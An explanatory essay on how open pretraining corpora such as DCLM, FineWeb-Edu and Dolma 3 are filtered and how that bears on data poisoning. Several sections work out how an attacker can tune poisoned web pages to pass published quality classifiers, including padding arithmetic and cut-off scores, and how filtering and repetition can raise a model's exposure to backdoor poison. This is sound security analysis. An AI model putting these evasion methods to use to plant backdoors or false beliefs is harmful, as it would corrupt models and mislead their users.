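# Public data-filtering recipes and the poisoning of language-model training corpora

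## How open training corpora are built and what their makers publish

Large language models learn mostly from web text. Much of the web is spam, menus, repeats and gibberish, so model builders first put it through a curation recipe, which is the ordered set of steps, code, classifiers and cut-offs that turns a raw web crawl into a training corpus. Companies mostly keep their recipes to themselves. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) calls them "closely guarded trade secrets". A few projects publish nearly everything. The best known are DCLM (from a large group of universities and companies), FineWeb (from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets) and Dolma (from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI).

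Researchers use these recipes to rebuild, study and improve the corpora, but attackers can use them too. Data poisoning means planting text so that a model trained on it behaves the way the attacker wants, and an attacker who has the published filters can test a text against them before putting it online. Two questions are how much publication helps attackers, if at all, and how filtering affects the risk of poisoning. Filtering discards nearly all of the crawled web, which could reduce the risk by removing poisoned pages or increase it by leaving the surviving ones in a much smaller corpus.

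### One page's way into a corpus

A hobbyist's web page explaining why most coasts get two high tides a day can enter an open training corpus through Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots running since 2007. Common Crawl stores the page's full HTML, so a program then has to extract the explanation from the surrounding menus and adverts.

The choice of tool for extracting text from web pages affects how well a model performs. In *DataComp-LM*, the paper behind DCLM, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained small models on text from three extractors and compared them on CORE, a score over 22 language tasks where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Models trained on text from two dedicated extraction tools scored 24.1 and 24.5, while the model trained on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies scored 20.7.

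RefinedWeb, an older corpus whose rules both DCLM and FineWeb reuse, provides the clearest running count of the documents left after the steps around extraction. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) describe these steps in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They first check each page's address and drop the page if its site is on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains (pornography, gambling, fraud and similar categories) or if the address contains too many suspect words. After extraction, they score the text with a classifier that recognizes 176 languages, and drop pages that have a top score below 0.65 or aren't in English. At this point 48% of the crawled documents remain.

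RefinedWeb then filters pages with rules based mostly on counts. A page fails if it repeats its own lines or phrases too often, is far too short or too long, or has too many symbols for its number of words. Another rule removes stray lines, such as navigation buttons and "like" counters, and discards the whole page if they make up more than 5% of it. After these rules, 23% of the crawl's pages remain. The last step removes duplicates, both near-copies of whole pages and long passages that recur word for word. In total, RefinedWeb's steps discard nearly 90% of the crawl.

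Penedo and colleagues deliberately used no machine learning apart from language identification, because they worried that a learned filter would introduce its own biases. Later projects added a quality classifier, a model that scores each document, and kept only documents that scored above a cut-off.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses "quality" to mean a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, which is a proxy for how well the trained model does on benchmarks. A page about tides could be entirely wrong and still resemble pages that improve benchmark scores. None of these steps checks pages for factual errors or poison.

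### DCLM

DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) began as a benchmark in which participants all filter the same pool of web text, train a model of fixed design on the filtered text and compare scores on 53 tasks. Li and colleagues built the pool from everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023. It contains 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

DataComp-LM introduces its own corpus, DCLM-Baseline. The recipe first cleans the pool of web text with RefinedWeb's rules. It then removes repeats with a Bloom filter, a compact record of text the program has already processed. Finally, a fastText classifier, a small, fast model that uses the words and word pairs in a text, ranks the remaining documents, and the recipe keeps the top 10%.

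FastText outperformed more elaborate filtering methods in a comparison on models of 1.4 billion parameters. The RefinedWeb rules alone gave a CORE score of 27.5. Selecting documents by asking a language model whether each would be helpful raised the score to 28.6, and keeping the text that a small language model predicted best raised it to 29.0. Filtering with fastText raised it to 30.2.

The choice of training examples for this classifier mattered more than the choice of method. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive and half negative. The negatives were ordinary web text from RefinedWeb. For the positives, the team tried conventional sources such as Wikipedia, and then a less conventional pair: OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and highly rated posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple words.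 With models of about 7 billion parameters, the CORE score was 35.7 when Wikipedia supplied the positives, 37.5 with a mix like the one behind GPT-3's filter, and 41.0 with OpenHermes and the Reddit posts. A high DCLM score therefore means, roughly, that a text reads more like a helpful answer than like the average web page.

The team also tested different cut-offs. Keeping the top 20% gave 38.7, the top 15% gave 39.8, and the top 10% gave 41.0, so they chose 10%.

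That 10% is a tenth of the documents that reach the classifier, after earlier steps have removed most of the pool. DCLM-Baseline holds 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the original 240 trillion. (The dataset card, DCLM Team's *DCLM-baseline*, rounds this to 4 trillion tokens and lists 3 billion documents.) It still contains many copies because the project deduplicated the pool in separate pieces. Li and colleagues report that removing exact copies across the whole corpus would leave about 2 trillion tokens, and removing near-copies as well would leave about 1 trillion.

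### FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb starts from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. A blocklist, an English score of at least 0.65 and a set of standard rules on quality and repetition bring these down to about 36 trillion tokens. Deduplication leaves 20 trillion, and further rules leave 15 trillion.

The deduplication uses a technique called MinHash. A program cuts each page into overlapping five-word sequences and boils them down to 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of 8. Call the similarity of two pages *s*: the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either. For any one of the 112 numbers, the chance that the two pages agree is *s*. The program treats them as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group, so the chance of catching a pair is

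1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

The chance that the program matches two pages as duplicates is about 77% if they are 75% alike, nearly 100% if they are 90% alike, and about 5% if they are 50% alike. The program then keeps one page at random from each cluster of duplicates.

Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated FineWeb across all 96 snapshots, expecting that removing more duplicates would give better results. This left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them hardly improved. They found that in a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the data that survived was worse than the nine tenths removed, with more adverts and more incoherent lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately instead, so a page that stays online for years can enter FineWeb many times, once for each snapshot that contains it.

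FineWeb's last filtering rules came from comparing a better and a worse version of its 2013 data, which the team had produced by accident. The team looked for simple statistics that distinguished the two, tested 16 candidate rules by training models, and kept three, whose thresholds the paper publishes. FineWeb drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, these rules remove about 22% of the tokens.

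FineWeb has no quality classifier. Its derivative FineWeb-Edu adds one for educational value, built differently from DCLM's. The team had the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because it might otherwise have favoured very technical pages. Rating all of FineWeb this way would have taken far too much compute, so they used 410,000 of the ratings to train a much smaller model to predict Llama's ratings. That model scored the whole corpus in 6,000 GPU hours, and FineWeb-Edu keeps the pages that scored 3 or more.

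The small model reproduces the large one's ratings imperfectly. On 50,000 ratings held back for testing, it reached an F1 score of 82% at the cut-off of 3 (F1 combines the share of selected pages that belonged in the selection with the share of pages belonging there that the model found). It also tends to score pages on education and history high and pages on business, entertainment and travel low. Even so, filtering with it improved accuracy in models trained on equal amounts of text, from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

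FineWeb-Edu holds 1.3 trillion tokens, a little under 9% of FineWeb. A less strict version holds 5.4 trillion, according to Hugging Face's technical report, *FineWeb*.

FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least 3, regardless of what else is in the crawl. DCLM keeps the top-ranked 10% of pages, so whether a page is included depends partly on how the other pages score.

### Dolma 3

Dolma 3, the corpus behind Ai2's Olmo 3 models, takes the ranking idea further. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) start from 252.6 billion web documents. Rules much like DCLM's cut these to 38.7 billion, and three rounds of deduplication leave 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorts the pages into 24 topics. Another, trained on DCLM's positive examples and two collections of chatbot conversations, scores their quality.

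The recipe ranks each page against other pages on the same topic, then divides every topic into 20 quality tiers and drops the lowest 40%. A page in a topic where most pages score poorly can therefore be kept with a score that would have excluded it from a topic where most pages score well.

Among the documents that pass the filters, the recipe includes more copies of the higher-quality ones, up to seven for the best tier. Experiments on small models determine how much of each topic goes in, and science and software get far more than their natural share. The finished training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 4.51 trillion come from web pages. The rest is mostly academic PDFs, code and mathematics.

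### What the projects release

| Project | Final data | Code | Classifier weights | Cut-off | Classifier's training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 3.8 trillion tokens, with a classifier score on each document | Yes | Yes | Top 10% by score | Sources named: OpenHermes 2.5 and r/ExplainLikeImFive against RefinedWeb |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | Yes | No quality classifier | Thresholds for the rules | None needed |
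| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion tokens, and a looser version of 5.4 trillion | Yes | Yes | Score of 3 out of 5 | Public, with Llama's ratings |
| Dolma 3 | Pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and the 5.93 trillion training mix | Yes | Yes, for quality and for topic | Lowest 40% of each topic dropped | Sources named: DCLM's positives plus UltraChat and WildChat, against RefinedWeb text |

The makers have documented their filtering thoroughly. DataComp-LM provides the DCLM classifier for download, with a note on what its two labels mean and how the team applied it. DCLM-Baseline includes the score of every document it kept, so a reader can also estimate the score cutoff for the top 10%. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* is divided into folders named by topic and quality tier, so each web page's file path shows how the classifiers labeled it. The pool also includes the tiers that the final mix leaves out, so a reader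 can see which pages failed as well as which passed.

Even the ratings used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier are public. An outside developer, kenhktsui, used them to train a lighter imitation, *FineWeb-Edu FastText classifier*, which handles more than 2,000 texts a second on an ordinary processor.

Other people routinely run these filters, as the makers hoped. The Olmo team, in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), tried both the DCLM and the FineWeb-Edu classifiers on its own web data. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* ran ten public classifiers, including those two, on crawled pages. This reuse means that the same few filters, or closely related ones, determine what goes into several corpora. Scoring a page with them takes no special access and very little money.

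### What a poisoner may want

A poisoned document is one that somebody wrote or altered to change the behaviour of a model trained on it. People might do this for different reasons.

Researchers worry most about backdoors, which are unwanted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a set phrase, called the trigger. For example, a model might normally write sound code but write code with a security hole when the prompt contains the trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

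A planted belief is a false claim that the poisoner wants the model to repeat to anyone who asks, without a trigger, such as that a certain product is safe or that a certain politician took bribes. It is easier to notice than a backdoor, but only if someone asks the right question and already knows the answer. A poisoner may instead want to make the model worse, perhaps out of anger at companies that scrape the web. That damage should show up in benchmark scores, which model builders watch closely.

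Web text is an obvious target for poisoning because anyone can put up a page without an editor's approval, and many established sites let visitors add text of their own. A poisoner does not have to break into anything, or even know who will train on the text. The people who assemble a corpus cannot read it all. At one document per second, one person would need more than 6,000 years to read DCLM's pool. Dolma 3 draws on snapshots from 2013 to 2024, so a page may sit in the archive for a decade before a model is trained on it.

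Security research has two terms for how much a poisoner knows about the filter. A white-box attacker has the exact filter and can run it without limit. A black-box attacker can see at most the filter's decisions, such as whether a given page appears in a released corpus, and often can't see even those. Both terms refer here only to the filter. Even a white-box attacker may have to guess how training will go, because the model may not exist yet when the attacker writes the page.

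Anyone who downloads the DCLM classifier has white-box access to that filter, and so to the quality step of every corpus whose builders use it unchanged. The same person is a black-box attacker against a company with a private recipe, though perhaps a well-informed one. Penedo and colleagues note that the unpublished training data of Llama 3 and Phi-3 went through an educational filter, and they then built a public filter of the same kind.

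## What an attacker gains from knowing the exact filter

An attacker who has downloaded the DCLM classifier can work out how much each word on a page raises or lowers the page's score, because fastText, the type of model DCLM uses, does little more than take an average.

### How fastText scores a page

*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) presented fastText, a text classifier that was often about as accurate as neural networks in the paper's tests but trained in seconds rather than half an hour to several days. A fastText model stores a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each word it covers. To score a page, the program averages the vectors of the page's words, multiplies each number in the average by a fixed weight, and adds up the results.

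An average of word vectors does not depend on the order of the words. Joulin and colleagues therefore also gave vectors to short runs of neighbouring words, and DCLM's classifier uses pairs. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but different pairs, so they can get different scores.

The program would get the same result if it applied the weights to each vector first and averaged afterwards. Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, use this fact to prove that a fastText model with two classes needs only one number per word. Their proof leaves word pairs aside, but fastText averages the pairs' vectors together with the words' vectors, so the same algebra covers both. Call each word or word pair an item, and call its single number its contribution. If a page has *N* items with contributions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, then

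*z* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *N*

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The score lies between 0 and 1 and rises with *z*, so a cut-off on the score is also a cut-off on the average.

The dataset user divonysus asked the DCLM project, in *what is the numerical fasttext threshold of quality filtration*, what score its top-10% cut-off corresponds to, and the project replied with a link to a public settings file. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer curation recipe that reuses the classifier, gives the score as 0.018112, or about −4 on the scale of *z*.

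A page can therefore pass even if the classifier gives it only a 2% chance of belonging with the positive examples (OpenHermes and the Reddit explanations). *The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) explains such scores as a comparison of how likely a text is among the positive examples and among ordinary web pages. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both, a score of 0.018 would mean that the text is about 54 times as likely among ordinary web pages. Most pages score even lower, and a poisoner's page only has to outscore them, so it does not have to imitate a Reddit explanation closely. The paper also found that filters of this kind work mainly by discarding bad pages, and that the pages they keep do not closely resemble the positive examples.

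### Writing a whole page or adding a comment

Suppose a page has *L* items with an average contribution of *c*₀, and someone adds *m* items with an average of *c*₁. The page's new average is

(*L*·*c*₀ + *m*·*c*₁) / (*L* + *m*)

The numbers in the following example are invented. A poisoned page has 300 items, which is about 150 words, since nearly every word also forms a pair with the next one. The items average −2, the cut-off is −0.5, and the attacker has some harmless text that averages +3. The page fails with 128 added items and passes with 129. The added text then makes up 30% of the page. That share would be the same for a page of any length, because it equals

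(cut-off − *c*₀) / (*c*₁ − *c*₀)

An attacker who has the filter can choose text with a high average and stop adding it as soon as the page passes. Without the filter, the attacker might choose text that averages only +1 and would need 300 items instead of 129. The attack would still work, but half of the page would be padding, and the attacker would not know whether that was enough to pass.

Controlling the whole page matters as much as knowing the filter. An attacker who can only post a comment is in a much weaker position, because a short comment barely changes the page's average. If a page of 1,000 items averages −2, a comment of 37 items averaging +3 raises it only to about −1.82. The comment would need 429 items to get the page past the cut-off, making it nearly half as long as the page. If the page already passes comfortably, the commenter doesn't need to know the filter. For example,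 a harmful comment of 37 items averaging −2 lowers a page that averages 0 only to −0.07.

How much an attacker gains from knowing the exact filter also depends on how badly the poisoned text scores unaltered. DCLM's classifier gives higher scores to text that reads like a helpful answer, so a false claim about a product might pass without any additions if it is written as a clear answer to a common question. This knowledge is more useful when the poisoned text looks nothing like an explanation, for example because much of it is gibberish.

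### The neural scorer behind FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb-Edu's classifier is harder to analyse. According to Nait Saada and colleagues, it builds on Arctic-Embed, a neural network that turns a whole document into a vector. The network processes words in context, so no word contributes a fixed amount to the score, and the same sentence might raise one page's score and lower another's. No simple formula gives how much text an attacker would have to add.

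Anyone can run the classifier on a draft, so an attacker can change a paragraph and run it again as often as they like, without the corpus makers noticing. Because the cut-off is a fixed score, each run shows whether the draft would pass that step.

Neural scorers are slower, but an attacker with a few hundred pages would hardly notice. The difference matters much more to a corpus builder. Gowtham and colleagues needed 30 minutes to classify 100 billion tokens with fastText and 1,290 minutes with a 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a neural network.

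### Good-word attacks on spam filters

Spammers faced much the same problem twenty years ago. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email to their messages. Lowd and Meek trained two common types of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Naive Bayes weights each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, while maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible. Both filters add up the weights of a message's words and compare the total with a threshold.

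Lowd and Meek then measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam past each filter. They compared an attacker who could only guess at good words with attackers who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked.

| Attacker's method | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from public text collections | 112 | 149 | None |
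| Find words that work | 59 | 20 | About 3,100 and 4,300 |
| Find the words that work best | 29 | 9 | About 62,000 and 69,000 |

An attacker with no access to either filter could still beat both. Detailed knowledge of the filter reduced the number of words needed by a factor of about 4 for naive Bayes and about 17 for maximum entropy. An attacker without access still had to choose words with some care, since random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, apparently because spammers were already using them.

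An attacker in 2005 also had to consider how many test messages to send. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Someone with a downloaded quality classifier needs almost no resources to run trials. At the 2,000 texts a second that kenhktsui's imitation of the FineWeb-Edu classifier handles, 69,000 trials would take about half a minute. With DCLM's classifier, the attacker could skip the trials and calculate the contributions from the file.

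These results do not apply directly to web pages. The spam filters added up their word weights, so a good word helped equally in short and long messages. FastText averages, so each added word counts for less on a longer page, and the number of words an attacker needs grows with the page's length.

The spam filters could also be fixed by retraining, a remedy that corpus builders mostly lack. Under attack, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and maximum entropy blocked almost none. Lowd and Meek retrained both filters with examples of the altered spam, and both then blocked about as much as they had originally. This worked because Lowd and Meek knew which messages were spam. Nobody labels poisoned web pages for the makers of DCLM, and training a better classifier does not update the copies that other people have already downloaded.

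### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers usually plan for an opponent who knows how the system works. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. His second rule was that a cipher should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, has to stay hidden. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system".

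In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek criticised earlier research on attacks as unrealistic for assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. That assumption is true for anyone attacking the quality-filtering steps of DCLM or FineWeb-Edu.

A quality classifier also has nothing that works like a key. The weights and the cut-off decide which pages pass, and the makers have published both. Even if they had kept the weights private and published only the method, an attacker could have trained an approximate copy. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes training a new fastText classifier with the same sources of positive examples as DCLM's. An attacker's copy would have somewhat different weights from the original, so the attacker would have to allow a margin for error.

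A quality classifier is a poor security barrier by Kerckhoffs's standard, which is unsurprising because its makers designed it to find useful training text rather than to resist attacks. The principle does not settle whether they should publish it, since disclosure can still make an attack easier.

### What the attacker still has to guess

DCLM keeps a top fraction of its pool, so the score a page needs can change from one crawl to the next. If the next crawl contains more well-written pages, the cut-off for the top 10% will be higher, and a page that would have barely passed in the earlier crawl will fail.

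An attacker can allow for a change in the cut-off by aiming well above the old one. In FLUX, Gowtham and colleagues ran DCLM's classifier on a Common Crawl snapshot from December 2025 and raised the cut-off from 0.018112 to 0.025119 after comparing several by training small models. That is a rise of 0.33 in *z*, which gives an idea of the margin needed. In the invented example, the same rise would increase the number of added items from 129 to 174.

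FLUX adds a second fastText classifier, which favours text similar to the questions in nine benchmarks, and keeps a page if either classifier passes it. The second classifier therefore cannot block a page that the first has passed, and it might admit some pages that the first rejects.

Timing limits the attacker more. DCLM's pool contains only pages that Common Crawl gathered before 2023, and the classifier came out in 2024. Nobody could have used the published file to prepare a page for DCLM-Baseline. The corpus is also available as text, so changing a web page now does not change the copy in the corpus. (A dataset released as a list of links would be different, because whoever controls a linked page could change it before the next download.)

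Publication therefore helps an attacker only when somebody applies the recipe again to newer pages. The attacker writes a page, tests it against the published filter, puts it online and waits for Common Crawl to collect it. A developer then has to run the same filter, or a similar one, on that snapshot. FLUX shows that such reuse happens. The snapshot that Gowtham and colleagues filtered could have contained a page written in early 2025 and tuned to DCLM's classifier. A developer who applies the classifier only to snapshots older than its release avoids this problem, though those snapshots could still contain pages poisoned without knowledge of the filter.

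The attacker also has to guess which of many recipes the next developer will use. Blu-WERP's makers tried a second classifier that used the highest-scoring part of their own data as positive examples. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes fastText classifiers for mathematics and web code, each trained on a million examples, with sequences of up to four words instead of two. Dolma 3 has a separate cut-off for each topic. Nait Saada and colleagues list models from several companies, including the first Llama and PaLM, whose filters used Wikipedia, or Wikipedia and books, as the standard of quality.

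These filters may be similar enough that a page tuned to one also does well on another. Nait Saada and colleagues compared classifiers with different positive examples and found that the top-scoring pages tended to move towards the same kind of text, the kind found in benchmarks. An attacker could also run a draft through several public filters and keep only a version that passes them all. This should improve its chances with a private filter, though only tests on real filters can measure by how much.

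## What heavy filtering does to the amount of poison a model sees

A filter that removes poisoned pages also removes far more harmless ones. How much poison a model is trained on depends on whether the filter removes a larger share of the poisoned pages or of the harmless ones, and on how much of the remaining text the developer can train on.

### Why developers discard most of the web

Each token a model trains on takes computing power, so a developer with enough for two trillion tokens looks for the two trillion that improve the model most. A good filter can also save a lot of computing. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi note in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* that 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu gave results comparable to 350 billion tokens without the educational filter. They built similar filters for other languages and tested them by training 1-billion-parameter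 models. Their approach matched the unfiltered baseline's MMLU score with as little as 15% of the training tokens.

A model trained on filtered web text can outperform one trained on the examples that the quality classifier learned from. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a later version of the study by Nait Saada and colleagues, reports that this can happen even when there are enough of those examples to train a model on them alone.

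Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much text the individual steps keep by running DCLM's published code on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from its pool. The English filter alone kept 28.2% of the tokens, and the rules against repetition alone kept 45.3%. All the RefinedWeb rules together kept 13%, and the full DCLM recipe kept 2.1%. That is somewhat more than the 1.6% that DCLM kept of its whole pool, perhaps because a small sample contains fewer duplicates.

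Stricter filtering does not always improve a model. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) found that aggressively filtering sources like Common Crawl could make a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected that strict selection favours pages that score well on the quality measure without being more useful. Nait Saada and colleagues later found that stricter selection generally improved the results of 350-million-parameter models on school science questions, but that the strictest selection hurt when the classifier's positive examples were mathematical web pages. They suggest that the surviving pages were too specialised.

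### How strict a filter should be

The best cut-off may depend on the size of the training run. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained more than 500 models on the selected text. They concluded that a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations does best with the top 3% of the text, and one of 10²³ with the top 30%. Their scaling experiments stopped at 10²², so the second figure is an extrapolation. Nait Saada and colleagues ran a similar comparison with quality classifiers and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They think the extrapolation probably explains the disagreement.

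Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. On their 670-million-token sample, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted test text better after training on everything than after training on any of five filtered versions. A 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever reaching that point for four of the five versions. Larger samples also required more training before unfiltered text gave better results. Compared with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, a 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, about three over a 2-billion-token sample and about ten over a 10-billion-token one.

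They extend these trends to DCLM's whole pool and estimate that training without a filter would become worthwhile at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest existing training runs. They expect filtering to remain important while computing power is scarce.

Developers also need enough text left after filtering. Messmer and colleagues kept 10% of the documents in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, because less text exists in those languages. This left about 70 billion tokens in each language.

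### Survival, retention and enrichment

Suppose a crawl contains *N* documents, of which *n* are poisoned. A recipe keeps a share *s* of the poisoned documents, the survival rate, and a share *r* of the ordinary ones, the retention rate. The filtered corpus then contains *n*·*s* poisoned documents and (*N* − *n*)·*r* ordinary ones. The poison fraction, counted in documents, was *n*/*N* before filtering and is now

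*n*·*s* / (*n*·*s* + (*N* − *n*)·*r*)

If poisoned documents are a tiny part of both the crawl and the filtered corpus, the lower half of this expression is almost exactly *N*·*r*, so the new fraction is approximately

(*n*/*N*) · (*s*/*r*)

Filtering therefore multiplies the poison fraction by about *s*/*r*, the enrichment ratio. A recipe that keeps 2% of ordinary pages halves the fraction if it keeps 1% of poisoned pages. If it keeps 10% of them, the fraction becomes five times as large, even though the recipe removes 90% of poisoned pages.

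Filtering cannot increase the number of different poisoned documents, because *s* is at most 1, but it can greatly increase the fraction of documents that are poisoned. The enrichment ratio reaches its maximum, 1/*r*, when every poisoned page survives. That maximum is 60 for a recipe that keeps a sixtieth of the web, but only about 1.8 for the Arabic filter and 1.5 for the Danish one, so those two filters could not concentrate poison much, however well an attacker prepared for them.

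When a recipe has several steps, the rates multiply, and some of the enrichment comes from steps that an attacker can pass with almost no effort. An English page almost always passes an English filter, while only 28.2% of the text in Mohri and colleagues' sample passed it. That step alone makes English poison about 3.5 times as large a share of the corpus. It does the same for harmless English pages, so the share of poison among English text does not change. The later steps kept about 7% of the English text, so they could concentrate poison among English pages by a factor of 13 at most. An enrichment ratio therefore means little unless we know which pages count as ordinary.

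A stricter cut-off affects careful and careless poisoners differently. If a developer keeps the top 10% of pages instead of the top 20%, a poisoned page ranked 15% from the top is removed, but one in the top 5% stays and makes up twice as large a share of the remaining pages. An attacker who knows the filter can more easily write a page that ranks that high. At the cut-offs Mizrahi and colleagues recommend, the ranking step could raise the poison's share by at most a factor of about 33 for a run that keeps the top 3% of pages, and about 3.3 for a run that keeps the top 30%.

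### A fixed token budget

A smaller corpus matters because the developer's token budget usually depends on money and computing power, and filtering does not shrink it. Call the budget *T* and the size of the filtered corpus *D*, both in tokens. If the model reads a random part of the corpus once, each document has a chance of *T*/*D* of being in that part. The expected number of poisoned documents that the model sees is

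*n* · *s* · *T* / *D*

The following numbers are illustrative, though the sizes are close to DCLM's. A pool holds 240 trillion tokens. Filtering leaves 4 trillion, or about 1.7%. The developer has the budget to train on 2 trillion tokens. An attacker has placed 1,000 poisoned pages in the pool.

| What the developer trains on | Poisoned pages available | Expected number the model sees |
|---|---|---|
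| Unfiltered pool | 1,000 | About 8 |
| Filtered corpus, 0.1% of poison survives | 1 | 0.5 |
| Filtered corpus, 1.7% survives | About 17 | About 8 |
| Filtered corpus, 50% survives | 500 | 250 |
| Filtered corpus, all of it survives | 1,000 | 500 |

Without filtering, the model reads only one page in 120, so it misses nearly all the poison. After filtering, it reads half of what is left. If poison survives the filter at the same rate as ordinary text, the model sees the same amount of poison as it would have without filtering, because there are fewer poisoned pages but it is proportionally more likely to read each one. If half the poison survives, the filter removes 500 poisoned pages, but the model sees 30 times as many as it would have without a filter.

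*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports planting backdoors in models of several sizes with 250 poisoned documents. The 250 in the table matches that number only because the example uses round numbers. With 100 poisoned pages in the pool, the model would see about 25.

These are averages, and the actual number varies by chance, proportionally more when the average is small. A training run would usually include between 3 and 14 poisoned pages if the average is 8, and between 228 and 272 if the average is 250. An attacker whose pages are more likely to survive filtering can therefore also predict the number more accurately.

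The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to read every page in the corpus, which may not hold in real training runs. Li and colleagues combined DCLM-Baseline with code and mathematics to make a dataset of 4.1 trillion tokens, and trained their largest model on 2.5 trillion, or about 61% of it. For the final phase, they switched to a mix in which 70% of the text came from DCLM-Baseline with a stricter classifier cut-off. They ran this phase twice, for 200 billion and 270 billion tokens, and combined the two resulting models. Only poisoned pages that scored high enough to pass the stricter cut-off would have had this extra chance of being in the training text, near the end of the run.

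### Reading a small corpus several times

If the training budget is larger than the corpus, the model trains on the corpus more than once. The number of different poisoned pages then cannot exceed *n*·*s*, but the total number of times the model trains on a poisoned page is still *n*·*s*·*T*/*D* and keeps growing.

If a stricter recipe in the same example leaves only half a trillion tokens, and 500 poisoned pages again survive, a 2-trillion-token training run goes through the corpus four times. The model then trains on poisoned pages 2,000 times, whereas with the 4-trillion-token corpus it trained on 250 poisoned pages, once each.

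Developers have reasons to train on the same filtered text more than once. Mohri and colleagues cite work by Niklas Muennighoff and others, who found that a model keeps learning from repeated text but gains less after about four passes. They also cite a 2025 study by Alex Fang and others, which found that repeating high-quality text can work better than using a larger, loosely filtered corpus when computing power is limited. Messmer and colleagues trained some of their models on 119 billion tokens from filtered datasets that held only about 70 billion, so the average page appeared about 1.7 times in training.

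A model can also train on the same page several times in one pass, because FineWeb and Dolma 3 both contain repeated pages. Dolma 3 includes up to seven copies of each top-tier document, so 100 poisoned pages in that tier could appear up to 700 times in the training mix.

Deduplication can also lower or raise the poisoned share of the corpus. Removing every near-copy from DCLM-Baseline would leave about a quarter of its tokens. Almost all the poisoned pages would disappear if they were near-copies of each other, but if each one was different, they would all stay and their share of the corpus would be nearly four times as large. Li and colleagues say that builders of larger training sets will need to understand how data quality, strict filtering, deduplication and repeated passes over the data affect one another.

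No pretraining study appears to have tested whether reading one poisoned document four times affects a model as much as reading four different ones once each. Souly and colleagues scattered poisoned documents at random through the training data, and their main experiments did not vary how often a model read the same one. In a side result, they needed more poisoned documents when each batch, the group of texts a model processes before adjusting itself, contained many of them. They suggest that the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned text. If so, a second reading should help the attacker because it adds another adjustment.

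The closest direct evidence comes from fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of poisoned and clean examples and measured how often they then showed a planted trait. In two sets of three runs, models trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, repeated ten times, showed the trait at average final rates of 72.0% and 76.7%. A single pass over about a million different examples gave similar rates when the number of training steps was the same. If the poison fraction was also the same, that pass contained nearly ten times as many different poisoned examples. Repeated examples therefore seem to have worked about as well as new ones in this experiment.

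That poison also had the odd property of working only when mixed with clean examples, which makes the result harder to apply to web pages. A model trained only on poisoned examples showed the trait at most 2.0% of the time, and a model trained only on clean ones never showed it. The researchers say that training at high poison fractions was nearly unstable with their settings, which may have contributed.

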